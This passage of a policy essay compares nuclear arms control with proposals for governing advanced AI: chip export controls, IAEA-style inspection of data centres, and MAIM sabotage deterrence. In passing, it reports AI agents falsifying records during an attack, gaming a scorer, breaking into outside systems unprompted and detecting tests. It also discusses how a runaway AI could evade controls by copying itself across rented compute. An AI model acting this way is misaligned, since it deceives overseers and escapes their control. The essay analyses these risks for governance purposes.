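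Chip controls can therefore do more for a country that wants to stay ahead than for one that wants to keep a particular ability out of everyone else's hands. The leader can use better methods too, and will still have more chips. But if the worry is that a model can help someone design a virus, even a large lead is little comfort once everyone has a model that can do so. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a government time but leave it to decide how to use that time, which seems right.

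### Renting what you may not buy

Unlike plutonium, chips can be used remotely, so a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without importing anything. BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's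 work among several buildings. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training, though better methods could undermine it. The 550 chips in the example above would fall below it if they were H100s.

The rule also depends on companies that earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. Nuclear controls have had the same problem. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took designs for uranium centrifuges home to Pakistan, bought many of the parts from European suppliers, and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Private ownership therefore weakens material controls but does not make them useless. For AI, it does more damage to secrecy, because companies can legally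 publish model weights and can profit from doing so.

Chip controls would also help somewhat against an AI agent that nobody controls, since it would need computers too. But the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a runaway agent has none. To find one, cloud companies would have to know who was really behind every large account. They would probably also need to share records because an agent, unlike stolen plutonium, could try to hide by copying itself and renting a little computing power from each of many companies.

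### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a group of American advisers, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading thinker, proposed that an international authority should control every uranium mine and run every dangerous atomic plant in the world. They didn't think inspection alone would work, because a country could quickly switch a peaceful plant to making weapons. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

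President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and then discuss controls. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further.

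The order of the steps was a problem because whichever side went first would be exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs with no way to check whether Stalin was building one. Stalin was building one, and he also expected the Americans and their allies to control the proposed international authority. The United States made its plan look less sincere by testing two atomic bombs at Bikini that July. Even after full disarmament, it would still have had the knowledge to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union lacked.

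An agreement on AGI would face the same difficulty between a leader and a follower. China would have to trust that a freeze wasn't meant to keep it behind, while Americans would worry that China was using the pause to catch up. NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, argues that China knows it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. The two fears can't both be right about the same freeze, but each government could still refuse to sign because of its own.

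Private ownership would make a proposal like Baruch's harder to repeat with AI. Truman could offer the bombs and the plants at Oak Ridge because the government owned them. An American president who offered to put frontier AI under an international authority would be giving away shareholders' property, and would need Congress, a great deal of money, or both. Limiting what companies may train would be easier, since governments routinely restrict what companies do with their property.

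### What the treaty and the agency do

The agreements that did work required less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, first signed in 1968, let the five states that had already tested bombs keep them for the time being, but those states promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that these other members keep their promise.

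A country tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and measure it, seal containers, and leave cameras running between visits. If their measurements don't match the country's report, they ask for an explanation and may measure again. They can't measure everything, so for the most sensitive material the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. A government that diverted this material would have to accept a very high risk of getting caught.

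No country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker cites a count of seven members that tried: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. North Korea first tested a bomb after announcing its withdrawal. The treaty doesn't fully explain this record, since many countries had little interest in a bomb or relied on American protection.

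The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst failure was in Iraq. Its inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb in secret, partly in neighbouring buildings. The world learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many countries then accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. Baker finds no major failure under the stronger system, but few countries have tested it. The agency also relies on tips from national spies to know where to look. In 2021 it still could not rule out undeclared nuclear material or activities in 60 of the 132 countries with the stronger rules.

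These rules already apply to companies, because private firms own many nuclear power stations. When other countries feared that inspections would disadvantage their nuclear industries, the states with nuclear weapons offered to let the IAEA inspect their own commercial plants. This offer was reportedly critical to reaching an agreement. The equivalent today would be for the US government to let foreign inspectors into a Google data centre before asking China to let them into one of Alibaba's.

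### Could inspectors check a data centre?

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, thinks they could if governments prepared for it. Advanced chips would have a built-in mechanism, such as a log of activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Owners would declare where their chips were, and inspectors would check that the chips were there and that the logs were intact. Governments could then compare the logs with the limits they had agreed on.

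Baker takes the likely objections and asks whether governments overcame a similar one for nuclear weapons:

- **Secret locations.** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which is more sensitive than the address of a data centre.
- **Stolen secrets.** Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid their design. An inspector of chips would similarly need a way to confirm what kind of work they had done without seeing a company's code or customers' data.
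- **Cost.** By Baker's rough estimate, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, if they covered only large-scale training in data centres. The special chips might cost more.
- **Lack of precedent.** Inspections of nuclear material began with research reactors and took decades to reach undeclared sites, so governments could start with a weak system and strengthen it later.

The privacy methods and the special chips still need a lot of work. Baker concludes that if this work succeeds, verification would be about as hard as problems governments have solved before, but does not claim that governments would agree on what to verify.

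Horowitz and Kahn think the whole nuclear model is wrong for AI. Nuclear technology has one overriding military use, while AI has thousands of ordinary uses. Owning even an old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, but owning an old AI model doesn't. The non-proliferation system is "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They would rather give the work to bodies that already set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and America's Food and Drug Administration.

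This is a convincing case against trying to control AI in general. Nobody could inspect every hospital and bank that uses a model. But Baker is writing about a small number of very large training runs, which are much more like enrichment plants than hospitals. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea unproven. People who want an AGI treaty have that case in mind.

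Safety standards can help prevent faulty products, but they are a poor way to restrain a bid for dominance. Aviation standards work well because every airline loses if planes crash. A country or company that expects to win the AGI race has a reason to ignore such standards, and a standards body can't do much about it.

The harder problem for Baker is that the amount of computing used to train a model may not show how dangerous it is. An inspector who finds 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium knows it could become a bomb, but one who finds that a company has trained a very large model still doesn't know what the model can do. One of Baker's example rules would stop a training run if the model's hacking ability reached a certain level on an agreed test. That requires a good test as well as chips that inspectors can trust, and the results can be unreliable if the model detects that it is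 being tested. A company could also obey a limit on training but defeat its purpose by running a million copies of a permitted model on AI research, using the same chips that serve its customers.

AI would be harder to inspect than uranium held in compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a model can act on its own. A company could comply with every limit on training and still lose control of a model that the limits allowed, since nobody knows at what size that danger begins. Inspectors would also have to consider whether AI agents had falsified the records. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records during the Hugging Face attack, which is a good reason to keep logs in hardware that no agent can edit.

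### Why neither side fired first

The third restraint, mutual assured destruction, did not require anyone to cooperate. Under it, each of two enemies can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Suppose one side has 1,000 warheads and an attack destroys 95% of them. The remaining 50 could still devastate 50 cities, so attacking first is suicidal. The United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in submarines and buried silos so that enough would survive to retaliate. In 1972 they also agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could shoot down the surviving warheads might be tempted to strike first.

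Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list what else the arrangement needed: a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, it is clear who launched it, the weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. The near-misses of 1961 and 1983 show that the list is a little idealised, but it explains why leaders who loathed each other held back.

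In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, proposed an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if one state was about to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would expect that state either to have them at its mercy or to lose control of the superintelligence and harm them all. Because every state would expect sabotage, none would try to build it.

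The sabotage would escalate, perhaps from secretly spoiling a rival's training runs to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres or power plants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this standoff is already forming. They want governments to make it safer by saying in advance what they would attack, talking regularly, and eventually letting inspectors in.

The comparison with mutual assured destruction is loose. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this proposal makes striking first the official policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) largely accept the difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and say the better comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States, China and Russia could all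 retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do when the United States struck it in 2025.

### Would anyone see the line being crossed?

Deterrence needs an act that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest treating fully automated AI research as that act, meaning research in which thousands of AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. It would also need so many computers, and they would give off so much heat, that it couldn't easily be hidden.

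Rivals can count the computers but would struggle to tell what the AI on them can do. Even the developers can't be sure, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance, as David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives his own views. Commercial competition helps a little, because companies have to release products that anyone can try. But rivals can't try unreleased models, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

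A state could also approach the line so gradually that no single step justified an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies. If that share rises by a few points every month, China would find it hard to decide when to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This is true, but the ambiguity is about how the United States would respond. Everyone would notice if the grid failed. With AI, the two sides could disagree about whether a forbidden act had happened.

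Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, which would clarify the line that triggers sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat meant to secure them. Nuclear history gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support. The Soviet Union refused inspections in its first arms-limitation agreements with the United States, which the two sides checked by satellite, but accepted them in 1987 for intermediate-range missiles. That took 15 years, though, and in the meantime satellites could at least count missile silos.

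### Would sabotage be enough?

A surprise attack on nuclear forces fails if it misses 5% of them. Sabotage of an AI project may also have to hit nearly everything. MIRI's essay mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2010. The worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a project with six months to go, and the work slowed in proportion, the project would finish about three weeks late. Developers can also restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved copy.

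Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotage each other, and both slow down, but he had not seen sabotage stop AI development. These are games, and the players may have lacked the nerve or knowledge to do more damage.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a critique from RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise another objection. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. To see how much this matters, let V be how much better success is than holding back, L how much worse a failed attempt is than holding back, and p the chance that sabotage works. Trying is worth (1 − p)V − pL, so the threat deters only if p is greater than V/(V + L).

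| Value of success | Extra cost of failure | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |

If a rival risks only some wasted money, sabotage has to be almost certain to work in order to deter it. A threat of war can deter even if the sabotage is unreliable, but then the restraint is the threat of war, with all its dangers. Abecassis, using the terms of deterrence theory, also concludes that denying a rival its goal is the safer kind of threat but is probably too weak in this case.

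Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is worth making even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research, and might choose slower and less alarming methods. If it carried on regardless, everyone would know its intentions. They add that the chip supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. All this could lengthen a race, and a few extra months for alignment research may be valuable, though that is a more modest benefit than the word "assured" suggests.

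### Would it start a war?

The American threat that deters attacks on the power grid might also deter attacks on data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could not be sure the United States would tolerate a damaging cyberattack on its AI industry, let alone a missile strike. Chinese leaders might accept a chance of American domination later rather than risk nuclear war now. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of targets involved without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories and is ready to attack on a guess.

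Hendrycks and Khoja say this criticism is misdirected. They argue that a race to superintelligence would tempt frightened states to attack whether or not anybody had a theory about it, and that clear warnings make mistakes less likely. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the race would otherwise be peaceful. It's less persuasive against Mazarr, who thinks superintelligence will come in many uneven steps, none of which would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, governments have little reason to panic unless somebody tells them that panic is rational.

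Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep up with each other, and above all make their societies harder to hurt. This suits a gradual race well but a sudden one badly, because Mazarr also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI systems. If China did the same, nobody could easily inspect either country's projects, or stop one that had gone wrong.

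Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney thought there was a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by six months. If it attacked, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are guesses, but they show that the theory needs several things to go right, and that a fairly sympathetic reader thinks it will probably fail.

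### When the target belongs to a company

Governments owned the nuclear plants and missiles of the Cold War, but a frontier data centre belongs to a company, or to investors who rent it to one, and may serve banks and hospitals as well as AI researchers. Delaney warns that an attack on it could therefore look like a much bigger act of aggression than the attacker intended. He suggests that anyone who wants this kind of deterrence should favour data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

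China would be threatening Washington over something that OpenAI or Google was doing. The threat would work only if Washington could make the company stop, and for now it has mostly voluntary promises from the companies. Washington would surely find stronger powers in a crisis, but Abecassis thinks a government might let its companies carry on because it feared losing the race if it interfered.

The threat of an attack may deter the companies more easily than the government. A president might accept a 20% risk of losing a data centre for the sake of global dominance, but the people who lent $41 billion to build it would not, especially as ordinary commercial insurance usually excludes acts of war. If lenders took the threat seriously, they could make a dangerous project unaffordable before any attack. Competition weakens this deterrent because an attack that crippled OpenAI would help Anthropic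 and Google. A saboteur would therefore have to threaten all the companies.

Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with guarding secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would work partly because AI companies have lax security, and Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that would follow from wanting sabotage to work. A company that weakened its security for this reason would make it easier for China to see and disable its models, but also for China, criminals or anyone else to steal them. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its weights better. Companies and their shareholders are very unlikely to accept weak security for the sake of strategic stability.

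### A threat that means nothing to the machine

The threat of sabotage gives a government a reason not to build a dangerous AI system. But once people have lost control of a misaligned system, the AI makes the decisions, and it might not care about a Chinese threat to bomb Virginia the way an American president would.

Someone could threaten the AI itself by promising to destroy the computers it runs on unless it behaves. An AI that pursues an aim would have some reason to respond, but not necessarily by obeying. It could copy itself to other computers, which no country can do with its cities, or behave well until it was safe from attack. Losing one copy may not be much of a penalty either, judging by the agents that ended their own runs in July so that others could learn about the scorer.

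Sabotage could still work as an emergency measure rather than a threat. If an uncontrolled AI were running in a few known data centres, its owners could cut the power, or a rival could do it if they refused. Both governments would then want the AI shut down, whereas in a Soviet missile attack on Washington their aims would have been opposed. They would need a way to tell each other quickly what had happened, and the government that had lost control of its most valuable technology would have to admit it.

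Autonomous systems could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. In 2026 several companies' models broke into outside systems without being told to. If one of them had broken into a Chinese data centre and damaged a training run, Beijing would have seen American sabotage, and Washington's explanation that a test had gone wrong would have sounded like a poor excuse. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their system does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage deters in any case. But a government that has just been attacked needs to know whether the attacker was a rival state or a machine acting on its own, and it may have only hours to find out.
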